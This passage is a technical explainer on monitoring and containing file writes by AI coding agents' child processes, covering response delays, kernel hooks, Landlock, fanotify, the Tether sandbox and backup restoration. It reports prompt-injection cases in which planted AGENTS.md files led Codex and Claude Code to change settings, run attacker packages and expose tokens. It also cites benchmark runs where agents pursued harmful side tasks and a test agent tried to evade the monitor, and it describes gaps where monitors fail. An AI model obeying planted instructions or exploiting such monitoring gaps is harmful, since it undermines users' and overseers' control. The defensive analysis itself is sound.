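In the four-process example, process 103 adds 68 bytes to `.bashrc`. The steps are:

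1. Process 103 calls `open`. The kernel checks the user's permission and returns a file descriptor.
2. Process 103 calls `write` with that descriptor and the 68 bytes.
3. The kernel checks that the process opened the file for writing. Any security module on the machine can still refuse the operation.
4. The kernel copies the bytes into its in-memory copy of the file and updates the file's size.
5. The call returns 68, the number of bytes written. Any program that now reads the file gets the new line.
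6. As the call ends, the monitor's code in the kernel records an event.
7. The event waits in a buffer until the monitor, an ordinary program outside the kernel, reads it.
8. The monitor adds the path and the lineage, then applies its rules.
9. If a rule matches, the monitor raises an alert.
10. A person or a program responds.

The write can be refused up to step 3. After step 5, any program with permission to read the file can see the new line, although some filesystems don't follow the POSIX standard, according to Arch Linux's copy of the `write` manual page. A program that reads the file during the call may get the new bytes slightly earlier.

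A program that needs its data on disk has to do more after the write, such as call `fsync`, as Jones explains in *Durability*. According to the Linux man-pages, a successful return from `write` on some filesystems doesn't even guarantee that the disk has room for the data, and the error may appear only in a later call.

Written data can take several seconds to reach the disk, but this delay gives a defender no extra time. A new shell reads `.bashrc` from the kernel's memory, so it can run the malicious line before that line reaches the disk.

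The kernel checks the user's permission only in step 1, not at each write. If a responder makes `.bashrc` read-only after process 103 has opened it, process 103 can still write through its open descriptor.

### Why monitors record at the end of the call

In step 2, a monitor can record only what the process requested. The write may still fail or store fewer bytes than requested, for example because the disk fills up. Agent-Warden waits for the return value because it shows whether the write succeeded and how many bytes were stored.

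Cui and colleagues left failed operations out of Agent-Warden's graph to prevent false links. As a result, the graph lacks attempts such as a refused write to `.bashrc`, which may be good evidence that something is wrong. A monitor that records each call when it returns could keep these attempts and mark them as failures.

Speed is the other reason. Agent-Warden puts each event in a buffer and lets the program continue, so the program never waits for the monitor to rebuild the graph. The program pays only for the recording itself, which is cheap:

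- *Waiting at the front door* (2026), a study of network monitoring, found that kernel programs that pass each event to a monitor outside the kernel typically take just over one microsecond. File monitoring may differ, so this is only an indication.
- *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured a monitor that checks file operations against a policy inside the kernel. It added about 240 nanoseconds to an operation that otherwise took 1,318. Finding the file's path accounted for about 70 percent of the added time.

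Suppose the install makes 20,000 writes. Recording them at one microsecond each adds 0.02 seconds. If each write had to wait 10 milliseconds for a verdict, the install would take 200 seconds longer.

### What adds up to the response delay

The response delay runs from the completion of the write to the moment a response takes effect:

response delay = capture + transfer + decision + action

Capture records the event in the kernel, and transfer sends it to whatever applies the rules. Decision covers everything from there to the alert, and action covers everything from the alert until the response takes effect.

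Let *D* be this delay and *U* the time from the completion of the write to the first harmful use of the file. The alert can prevent the harm only if *D* < *U*. The response must also deal with the file, since the alert alone leaves the malicious line in place.

Capture takes about a microsecond, so it rarely matters. Transfer is usually quick too, but it takes longer when the monitor falls behind. In the earlier example of a monitor that handles 6,000 events a second, an event at the end of a full queue of 16,384 waits about 2.7 seconds.

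The decision can take much longer than the computation behind it, because the detector may have to wait for more evidence. Elastic's ancestry rule requires two different detections, so it can't fire until the second one arrives. If the second detection can only happen after the attacker's program starts, the alert will always come after the harm has begun.

### Streaming rules, schedules, snapshots and people

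A streaming rule checks each event as it arrives. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 23 microseconds from intercepting a system call to reaching a decision, with 99 percent of decisions made within 41 microseconds. These figures come from the system's own timers in a small study and exclude the time taken to act on the decision.

Ghimire and colleagues write that the system can deny a call, but also that it evaluates its policies asynchronously to avoid delaying the kernel. These claims are hard to reconcile for short calls, because an operation that takes one or two microseconds will finish long before a decision that takes 23 microseconds.

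The closest published figure to a full response delay comes from work on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi, 2026) describes a prototype that watches for bulk encryption and changes a setting in SELinux, a Linux security module, to refuse further writes. The median time from the first write attempt in the audit log until the refusal took effect was 16 milliseconds with simple rules and 28 with a machine-learning model.

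In tests on live ransomware, the rules stopped each sample after it had written 10 to 13 kilobytes, and the model stopped each after 15 to 20 kilobytes. The prototype isn't ready for ordinary use. It used more than 30 gigabytes of memory and often pushed the processor close to its limit, mostly because of how it collects and processes data.

Begovic and colleagues cite an earlier detector that needs only 115 nanoseconds per event, but that figure covers the decision alone. The 16 milliseconds also include gathering evidence and enforcing the refusal, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

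Elastic's ancestry rule is scheduled to run every five minutes, so an alert that arrives from the laptop at a random moment waits two and a half minutes on average and five at most, plus the time the search takes. The rule selects events by when Elastic's server received them, not when they happened. A laptop that uploads its data late can still trigger the rule, but the time it spent offline adds to the delay.

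With before-and-after snapshots, the delay depends on when someone takes the second snapshot. Chen and colleagues compared the agent's files before and after each run, so this method can't raise an alert until the run has ended. A company that compares files once a night would learn of a change 12 hours later on average. Chen and colleagues also gave each run a single verdict and ran Falco on a recording, although it can work on live events, so their results show how often the detectors fired but not how soon.

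Human review is probably the longest part of the delay in most companies. Under Elastic's instructions for its rule, the analyst should identify the AI tool, read the underlying alert, inspect the command lines and look for related alerts and network activity. If these checks confirm abuse, the analyst should disable or restrict the tool, remove malicious extensions and replace any exposed keys.

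False alerts add to the delay. In the earlier example, 1,000 runs a day produced about 350 false alerts, each taking five minutes to review. One analyst working eight hours could review 96 of them, so the backlog would grow by about 250 a day, and a real alert could wait behind hundreds of false ones.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the full response delay for a file write by an AI agent's child process. Cui and colleagues measured how much Agent-Warden slows a program down, but left the timing of its individual stages to future work. The two days in Elastic's investigation come from a single case, so they don't show how quickly a team usually handles an alert.

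### When a harmful write takes effect

The same delay can be harmless for one file and far too long for another:

| Time to effect | Examples | What a late alert can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| On completion | A program encrypts, empties or deletes a file | Limit the damage to other files |
| Almost at once | An installer writes a script and runs it; Cursor reloads a project's hook settings after a change | Prevent harm only with a fast automatic response |
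| At the next login, terminal or agent session | `.bashrc`, `AGENTS.md`, `MEMORY.md`, most agent settings | Prevent harm if someone repairs the file first |

Ransomware harms a file as soon as the write completes, so *U* is zero for the first file. Begovic and colleagues' prototype is useful because an attacker wants to encrypt thousands of files, and the prototype stops the process after the first few kilobytes. If an attack needs only one small write, such a system has nothing left to stop.

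The type of file doesn't fully determine the category. Settings usually take effect when a program next starts, but some programs watch their settings files and reload them immediately. A defender therefore has to know how each agent loads its files.

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, published tests of how coding agents respond to planted instruction files. The tests found effects both in the same session and in later sessions. According to *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the company ran them after finding a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's approval.

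Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that in more than 90 percent of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's package, or in most tests a harmless stand-in. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project.

Claude Code was harder to fool. With a different planted file, it made a harmful settings change in about half the attempts. The change normally took effect the next time Claude Code started in the same folder, but in about a fifth of tests the researchers could run code in the same session.

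An alert within a few minutes could have been early enough to protect the later Codex sessions, if someone restored the settings before the user started Codex again. It would probably have been too late to stop the package installation, which Codex ran right after changing the settings. The same-session cases with Claude Code also leave little time to respond, though Help Net Security doesn't give the interval in seconds.

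The change to Claude Code's settings also exposed the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Restoring the settings file would not undo that, so the user would also have to replace the token.

A vendor ran these tests on files it chose, and Help Net Security reports percentages without the number of attempts. The tests are good evidence that both kinds of effect can happen, but not of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

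On the customer's computer, Forever Security says it stopped the agent from installing the package before any code ran. `AGENTS.md` was already in place by then, so the response prevented harm even though it came after the write. But stopping the install wouldn't reverse a settings change Codex had already made, as it did in the tests. A process-tree monitor would also have had its first chance to detect the compromise when the settings changed, because `AGENTS.md` came from a website and not from a program the agent had started.

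### The install script's two writes

Process 103 wrote to `.bashrc` at 14:02:07.318 and to `AGENTS.md` three milliseconds later. If a streaming rule flagged the first write and something killed process 103 within those three milliseconds, `AGENTS.md` would remain unchanged. Begovic and colleagues' rules have a 16-millisecond delay, so the response would arrive 13 milliseconds after the second write. Their detector would probably not flag either write, since the two add only 200 bytes and don't resemble bulk encryption.

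The attacker's new text is still harmless because no program has used it. Suppose the developer opens a new terminal at 14:10 and starts a new agent session at 14:40. The table assumes that each design flags both writes and that the response removes both additions. The times are invented, except for the 16-millisecond delay and the five-minute schedule.

| Design | Additions removed at | Before the new terminal? | Before the new agent session? |
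|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming rule, automatic repair after 16 ms | 14:02:07 | Yes | Yes |
| Rule that runs every five minutes, automatic repair | 14:05 | Yes | Yes |
| The same rule, with an analyst who takes 30 minutes | 14:35 | No | Yes |
| Nightly file comparison, automatic repair | 02:00 the next day | No | No |

Replacing the five-minute schedule with a streaming rule would not help against this attack, but repairing the file automatically would protect the terminal by removing the 30-minute wait for an analyst. However, automatic repair could also undo a harmless installer's edit to `.bashrc`.

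The developer might also open a terminal much sooner. If new terminals open at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance that the response comes first is

P(*D* < *U*) = e^(−*D*/*m*)

If a developer opens a new terminal every 30 minutes on average, a delay of two and a half minutes gives a 92 percent chance of being in time, and one hour gives a 14 percent chance. The true chances may be lower because real behaviour is less random. Developers often open a new terminal straight after an install because a newly installed command may not work until they do.

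The temporary shells that an agent uses for single commands are less of a concern, because Bash normally reads `.bashrc` only when it starts an interactive shell. But some agent software may load the file deliberately, which would run the malicious line much earlier.

`AGENTS.md` may also take effect without a new session. In NVIDIA's test, Codex followed an `AGENTS.md` that a malicious library had written during the same task. If the agent in the example opens the file while it is still adding the library, *U* may be only a few seconds, and the five-minute rule would be too late.

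### Why killing the process leaves the write in place

Killing process 103, an obvious automatic response, stops that process from writing again but doesn't undo the change to `.bashrc`. The added line remains because the file doesn't depend on the process that wrote it.

Even a kill signal that arrives during the write may come too late. According to the documentation for Tetragon, an open-source tool that uses eBPF to monitor and restrict programs, killing a process during a `write` call doesn't guarantee that the data stays out of the file. Haesbaert, writing for Elastic, explains that the kernel can't simply end a process in the middle of its work because the process may hold locks and other shared resources that it must release before it exits.

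A small write, such as the 68-byte one, will therefore normally finish. A large one may stop partway, leaving in the file the bytes the kernel has already copied. For a settings file, a partial write can be worse than a complete write or none at all, because the agent may fail to read the file and fall back on its defaults.

The process that wrote the file has often exited before the alert fires. Process 103 exits soon after its second write, and by the time a five-minute rule runs, the kernel may have given the number 103 to another program. An automatic response that identifies the process only by its number could kill that program instead. The response also has to cover any children that process 103 left running, since killing a parent doesn't normally end its children.

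Some responses to the alert can trigger the harm. If the monitor kills the agent and the developer restarts it, the new session immediately reads the altered `AGENTS.md`. An analyst who opens a terminal under the developer's account to investigate will run the new line in `.bashrc`.

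## Blocking the write, holding it back, or undoing it

Killing process 103 doesn't remove the line it wrote to `.bashrc`, so protecting the file takes a different response. The kernel can make process 103 wait for a decision and then refuse the write. A sandbox can keep the change away from the real file until a policy approves it. If neither prevents the change, a backup can restore the old file. A later decision can draw on more evidence, but it gives the attacker's change more time to do harm.

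### Refusing a write inside the kernel

Before Linux opens, writes, renames or deletes a file, it calls a security hook, a fixed point at which a security module can refuse the operation. If a module refuses, the program gets an error and the file stays as it was. The ordinary permission check still applies, so a module can only restrict access further.

AppArmor uses these hooks to enforce a profile, written by an administrator, that lists the files a program may read or change. An eBPF program can also attach to the hooks and refuse an operation. Tigera, which sells security software, points out in its blog post *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* that this works on agents already running, without changing them. Tigera also accepts that eBPF is better at limiting what a process may touch than at judging content. For a write, the kernel passes the hook the open file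 and the kind of access, but not the bytes being written.

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first lists the kinds of access to control, such as writing, creating and deleting files, and then the folders where they are still allowed. Once it applies these rules, the kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions and can add more, but cannot remove any.

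Landlock's limits therefore follow the process tree, as a monitor's marks do. Suppose a launcher allows writing only in `/home/dev/app` and a temporary folder, and then starts the agent. Process 103 inherits this limit, so it can't open `.bashrc` for appending.

`AGENTS.md` is harder to protect because it is in the project folder, where the agent has to work. A Landlock rule can only grant access, and within one set of rules, granting access to a folder also grants it to everything inside. The launcher therefore can't allow the folder and exclude one file in it. It would have to grant access to every other file and subfolder separately, and the agent then couldn't create new files in the project's main folder.

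The protection also depends on the kernel version. Landlock couldn't restrict truncation before its third version, and Salaün recommends that programs drop any restriction the running kernel doesn't support. This keeps programs working on older systems, but the same launcher protects less there. Like process marks, Landlock's limits don't apply to a container that Docker's background service starts for the agent.

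### Asking a monitor outside the kernel

A monitor outside the kernel can make the decision too, using more elaborate rules. With fanotify's permission events, the attempt to open `.bashrc` goes like this:

1. Process 103 calls `open`. The kernel queues a permission event and suspends the process.
2. The monitor reads the event, which identifies the file and process 103.
3. The monitor looks up the lineage, applies its rules and writes back an answer.
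4. The kernel opens the file or returns an error.

*fanotify(7)* lists permission events for opening a file, reading it and opening it to execute it, but none for renaming, deleting or changing permissions. A monitor that relies on fanotify alone could stop process 103 from appending to `AGENTS.md`, but not from renaming another file over it. The event also doesn't include the flags of the `open` call, so the monitor can't tell from the event alone whether a process is opening `.bashrc` to change it or only to read it, as every new terminal does.

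macOS gives a monitor more control. Its authorization events also cover the operations that fanotify's permission events leave out, and the event for an open includes the requested kind of access. On both systems, however, the monitor decides on the open before the process has supplied the new text.

The monitor has to decide quickly because the process is blocked until it does, as is any program waiting for that process. If the monitor opens a file that needs its own permission, it can end up waiting for itself and stall everything else too. fanotify prevents this for the descriptor it attaches to an event, but not for other files the monitor opens.

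macOS sets a deadline for each answer and terminates a monitor that misses it. On Linux, if the monitor crashes, the kernel lets the waiting operations through. A crash therefore turns the blocking off, much as a crashed hook normally does in Claude Code and Cursor.

A monitor that decides whether to allow a write while the process waits can use the path, the lineage and the process's history. It can't use anything that happens later, such as the second detection that Elastic's ancestry rule needs. False positives are also more disruptive when the monitor blocks writes than when it only sends alerts. The Falco rule in the self-state study fired in 21 of 60 harmless runs, and a blocking version would have interrupted the agent's work in all 21. ActPlane lets a company choose the response for each rule, so the company can block only writes that are almost never legitimate.

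### Six ways to change one file

Chen and colleagues tested how well file controls protect `MEMORY.md` from the agent that normally maintains it. A trusted supervisor applied one of five controls, and a process running under the agent's account then tried to change the file in six ways. The researchers used a fresh file for each attempt and checked its final state instead of relying on error messages.

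| Control | Overwrite, append or truncate | Restore write permission, then overwrite | Rename another file over it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, owned by the agent | Refused | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Read-only, owned by the administrator | Refused | Refused | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Immutable flag | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| AppArmor | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
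| Landlock | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Read-only permissions protect a file's contents but not its name, which is stored in the folder. An agent that can create files in a folder can therefore normally delete a read-only `MEMORY.md` or put another file in its place. The immutable flag, which only an administrator can set or clear, prevents both, as do AppArmor and Landlock.

However, those three controls also rejected an update that an operator had approved. None of them examines the text, so they couldn't distinguish the approved write from the malicious one.

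The test covers one file on one Linux system, so it doesn't prove that the three controls close every route. The main result is still convincing, because the gaps and refusals follow from how Linux defines permissions and would recur on another machine.

Chen and colleagues suggest separating updates to self-state from ordinary writes, for example with a trusted "broker". In the four-process example, the broker would run under another account and be the only program able to change `AGENTS.md`. The agent would send it each proposed note, and the broker could show the text to the developer and wait as long as necessary. A direct write by process 103 would fail.

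The researchers did not build such a broker, but their data suggest how often it would interrupt the developer. In 236 harmless sessions, the agent averaged 1.28 writes to self-state per session and never made more than four. That rate seems tolerable, although these were test tasks and real projects may need more writes. A broker also wouldn't help if the developer approved a malicious note that looked plausible.

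### Running the command in a disposable layer

Another approach lets the command run but holds back its results. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a research prototype, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and Google, that handles each of the agent's commands in five steps:

1. It puts a temporary layer over the file system. Programs can read the real files, but every change goes to a scratch folder.
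2. It runs the command and uses `strace` to record the system calls of all its processes.
3. It sends outgoing network traffic through a local proxy, which holds each request until the policy has approved the command's actions so far.
4. It translates the record into simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", along with the files and network addresses involved.
5. If the policy allows every action, it applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

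Much of Tether is process-tree monitoring. It follows forks, program launches and file descriptors, and records which program made each change and that program's parent. But it approves or rejects each change before the real file is modified. No program outside the layer can use the new contents until the policy has approved them, so an attacker has no response delay to exploit.

In the four-process example, a policy could forbid install scripts from changing `.bashrc` or `AGENTS.md`. Process 103 would write to both files and get the usual success message, but only the scratch folder would change. Tether would then discard everything the command had written, including the library the developer wanted, because it accepts or rejects the command's file changes as a whole. It also couldn't recall any network request the proxy had already forwarded.

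Tether doesn't combine easily with Landlock. According to Salaün, the kernel treats the layers of an overlay file system and the merged view that programs use as separate sets of files, so Landlock rules for one don't restrict the other. A company that wanted to use both Tether and Landlock would have to write its Landlock rules for the merged view.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether gives each file a security label, which lets the policy take earlier commands into account. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, and upload status reports to GitHub, but the user wants the inventory itself to stay inside the company.

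Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*, with Public ranking below Sensitive. At the start,

σ(`servers.csv`) = Sensitive and σ(`report.txt`) = Public

A simplified rule allows the agent to upload *f* only if σ(*f*) ≤ Public. The agent then proposes three commands:

| Command | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public ≤ Public is true | Allowed |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | No rule applies | Allowed; σ(`report.txt`) becomes Sensitive |
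| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive ≤ Public is false | Denied |

The two upload commands are identical, so a check that looked only at the command's text would allow both or deny both. If the agent first copies the inventory through a temporary file, each copy keeps the label, so the rule still applies.

Unlike the marks in Agent-Warden, these labels can also go down. If the agent later copies a public file over the report, the report normally becomes public again. But Tether also keeps a label for the agent. When a command prints text from a sensitive file, the text enters the model's prompt and the agent's label rises to Sensitive. None of the published actions lowers it. Under the policy the researchers tested, the agent can then send data only to the local network and approved services.

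System calls don't show how a program uses what it reads, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as derived from the first. This avoids missing a real flow of data but sometimes infers one that never happened.

Labels could also help protect self-state. A policy could mark web pages and downloaded files as untrusted and refuse changes to `AGENTS.md` once the agent has read one. That would stop a doctored page from planting instructions there, but it would also stop the agent from noting a coding convention after looking up documentation. In the 13 matched pairs where Chen and colleagues put the text in a file, marking that file as untrusted would have blocked both the clean and the malicious update.

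### How Tether performed on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews the agent's actions.

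| Monitor | Collection | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | MonitoringBenchHonest | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | MonitoringBenchHonest | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| Tether | LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
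| Auto Mode, default rules | LinuxArena | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | LinuxArena | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Auto Mode missed harmful actions inside scripts, which fits the weakness in tool-level checks that showed up in the ActPlane tests. But when given Tether's policy, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless LinuxArena runs than Tether did.

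The 100 percent applies only to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could record and interpret it. The researchers left the other runs out of the table and analysed them separately:

- **Harm that depends on meaning.** In 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs, someone would have to read the content to recognise the harm. An example is a malicious change to code in a file that the agent may edit. A harmful sentence in an `AGENTS.md` that the agent may update would also fall into this group.
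- **Background processes and databases.** Another 36.3 percent and 71.5 percent involved these. Tether can't follow data through them yet, but a stricter policy can block them entirely or ask the user.

The paper doesn't make clear which totals these percentages refer to, so readers can't combine them with the results in the table into one overall detection rate. It also doesn't report how often the stricter policy would stop harmless work, which could be often, since developers regularly start test servers and use databases.

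The false-positive rates may also be higher on new work. A language model helped write the policy's 24 rules and revised them after trials on benchmark runs, until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. For each task, the researchers used the task's description to specify which files were sensitive and which addresses were permitted, without using information about the harmful side tasks. A company would have to specify these files and addresses for its own projects.

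Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't requested in the task, and 7 involved undeclared network addresses. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. This is reasonable for security, but some of the file changes were part of package installations, so the user would still see an ordinary install fail. In the remaining 17 runs, the agent opened secret or sensitive files, for instance by searching every file on the machine.

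If one run in 1,000 is an attack, as assumed earlier, Tether's overall false-positive rate of 4.7 percent would mean stopping about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one.

They also wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. The proofs hold only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. To check the translation, they ran randomised tests and had another agent try to get around the monitor in 10 small tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the errors they found, such as missing support for hard links. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain.

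Tether's speed is also unclear. The researchers say that `strace` slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no figure. They expect eBPF to be faster.

### Restoring the earlier file

A backup can reverse a write that has already reached the real file, provided the attacker can't also destroy the backup. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking a snapshot of the agent's files, making one legitimate update, corrupting the files and then restoring the snapshot. They kept the snapshot either under the agent's own account or under a separate account that the agent couldn't write to.

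| Where the backup was | Attack on the files only | Attack that also destroyed any backup it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's account | Restored | Backup lost |
| Under a separate account | Restored | Restored |

In a further test, the researchers tried eight attacks that covered different kinds of self-state and different operations. The protected backup restored the files after all eight. The restored files matched the originals byte for byte and passed a separate check that they worked.

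Claude Code's own snapshots would not have helped with process 103, because they cover edits the agent makes with its editing tools, not changes made by a program that a shell command starts.

Every successful restore in the main test also removed the legitimate update made after the snapshot. The researchers built this loss into the test, so they used their 236 harmless sessions to estimate how much a restore would normally lose. The agent changed self-state in 150 of those sessions, altering 1.56 items on average and at most three. Rolling back a single session would therefore usually lose little. The loss could be greater if the last good snapshot were a week old, but the researchers didn't measure that.

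Choosing which snapshot to restore is harder than restoring it, because a recent one may already contain the attacker's change and an older one discards more legitimate work. In the tests, the researchers knew which snapshot was good.

The process-tree record can help here because it gives the time of the first suspicious write. Process 103 changed `.bashrc` at 14:02:07, so if the company takes hourly snapshots, the one from 14:00 should be free of that change. The record also allows a smaller repair because it shows that process 103 appended 68 bytes to the file, which grew from 3,526 to 3,594 bytes. If nothing has changed the file since, a responder can cut it back to 3,526 bytes. If the developer has added an alias below the malicious line, the responder can remove only those 68 bytes. Chen and colleagues did not test such selective repairs.

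### Finding what else the attacker changed

A repaired `.bashrc` is of little use if the malicious line has already run. Lineage lets a responder work outwards from the first alert:

1. Follow the parents of process 103 up to the package installer, which identifies the package. Other projects that use the same package may need checking too.
2. List every file that the installer and its descendants changed. This turns up `AGENTS.md`, even if only the write to `.bashrc` raised an alert.
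3. Find out which processes have read those files since. In the earlier timeline, a terminal opened at 14:10 and would have read `.bashrc`.
4. List what those processes then started, changed, read and sent.

If the monitor loses no events, it should identify files and writers reliably, as in the self-state study. The last two steps are harder because they need a record of reads, and programs read far more files than they write. A monitor that keeps only create and write events can support only the first two steps.

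Even a complete record may not show what an attacker obtained. If the malicious line downloaded a program that read an SSH key and then opened a network connection, the record may not show whether the program sent the key, so the safe assumption is that it did.

Restoring files cannot reverse several kinds of harm:

- **Copied secrets.** An attacker who has a password, key or login token can keep using it until the user replaces it.
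- **Changes on other machines.** If the agent has committed the altered `AGENTS.md` and pushed it to a shared repository, colleagues may already have their own copies.
- **Instructions already in use.** An agent session that has loaded the malicious text keeps it in its prompt after the file is clean, so the user has to end the session.
- **Later work by the agent.** Code or notes that the agent wrote while following the malicious instructions may look like its ordinary output, and someone has to review them.

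The first two also limit what Tether can do once its proxy has forwarded a request.

### Choosing a response for each file

| Response | When it acts | What it needs to know | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | After the write | Enough to justify an analyst's attention | Analysts' time, and any harm before they respond |
| Blocking | Before the write, while the program waits | Which process or account may change which file | Refused legitimate updates, and a short delay for each check |
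| Holding back | After the command runs, before its changes reach the real files | What the command read, changed and sent, and which data are sensitive | Slower commands, a policy to maintain, and the loss of a whole command's changes when the policy refuses one |
| Undoing | After the write, once someone or something has noticed it | Which files changed, and when they were last good | Protected storage, and the loss of some later legitimate changes |

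A company can use different responses for different files. For `.bashrc`, blocking is probably worth the disruption, because most coding tasks don't require the agent to change it. Some legitimate installers would fail, but the error would be visible and the developer could run them by hand.

`AGENTS.md` needs different treatment if the agent is supposed to maintain it. A company could let the agent write to it directly, keep protected backups, and alert on changes made by install scripts. A developer who gets an alert should check the file before starting the next agent session.
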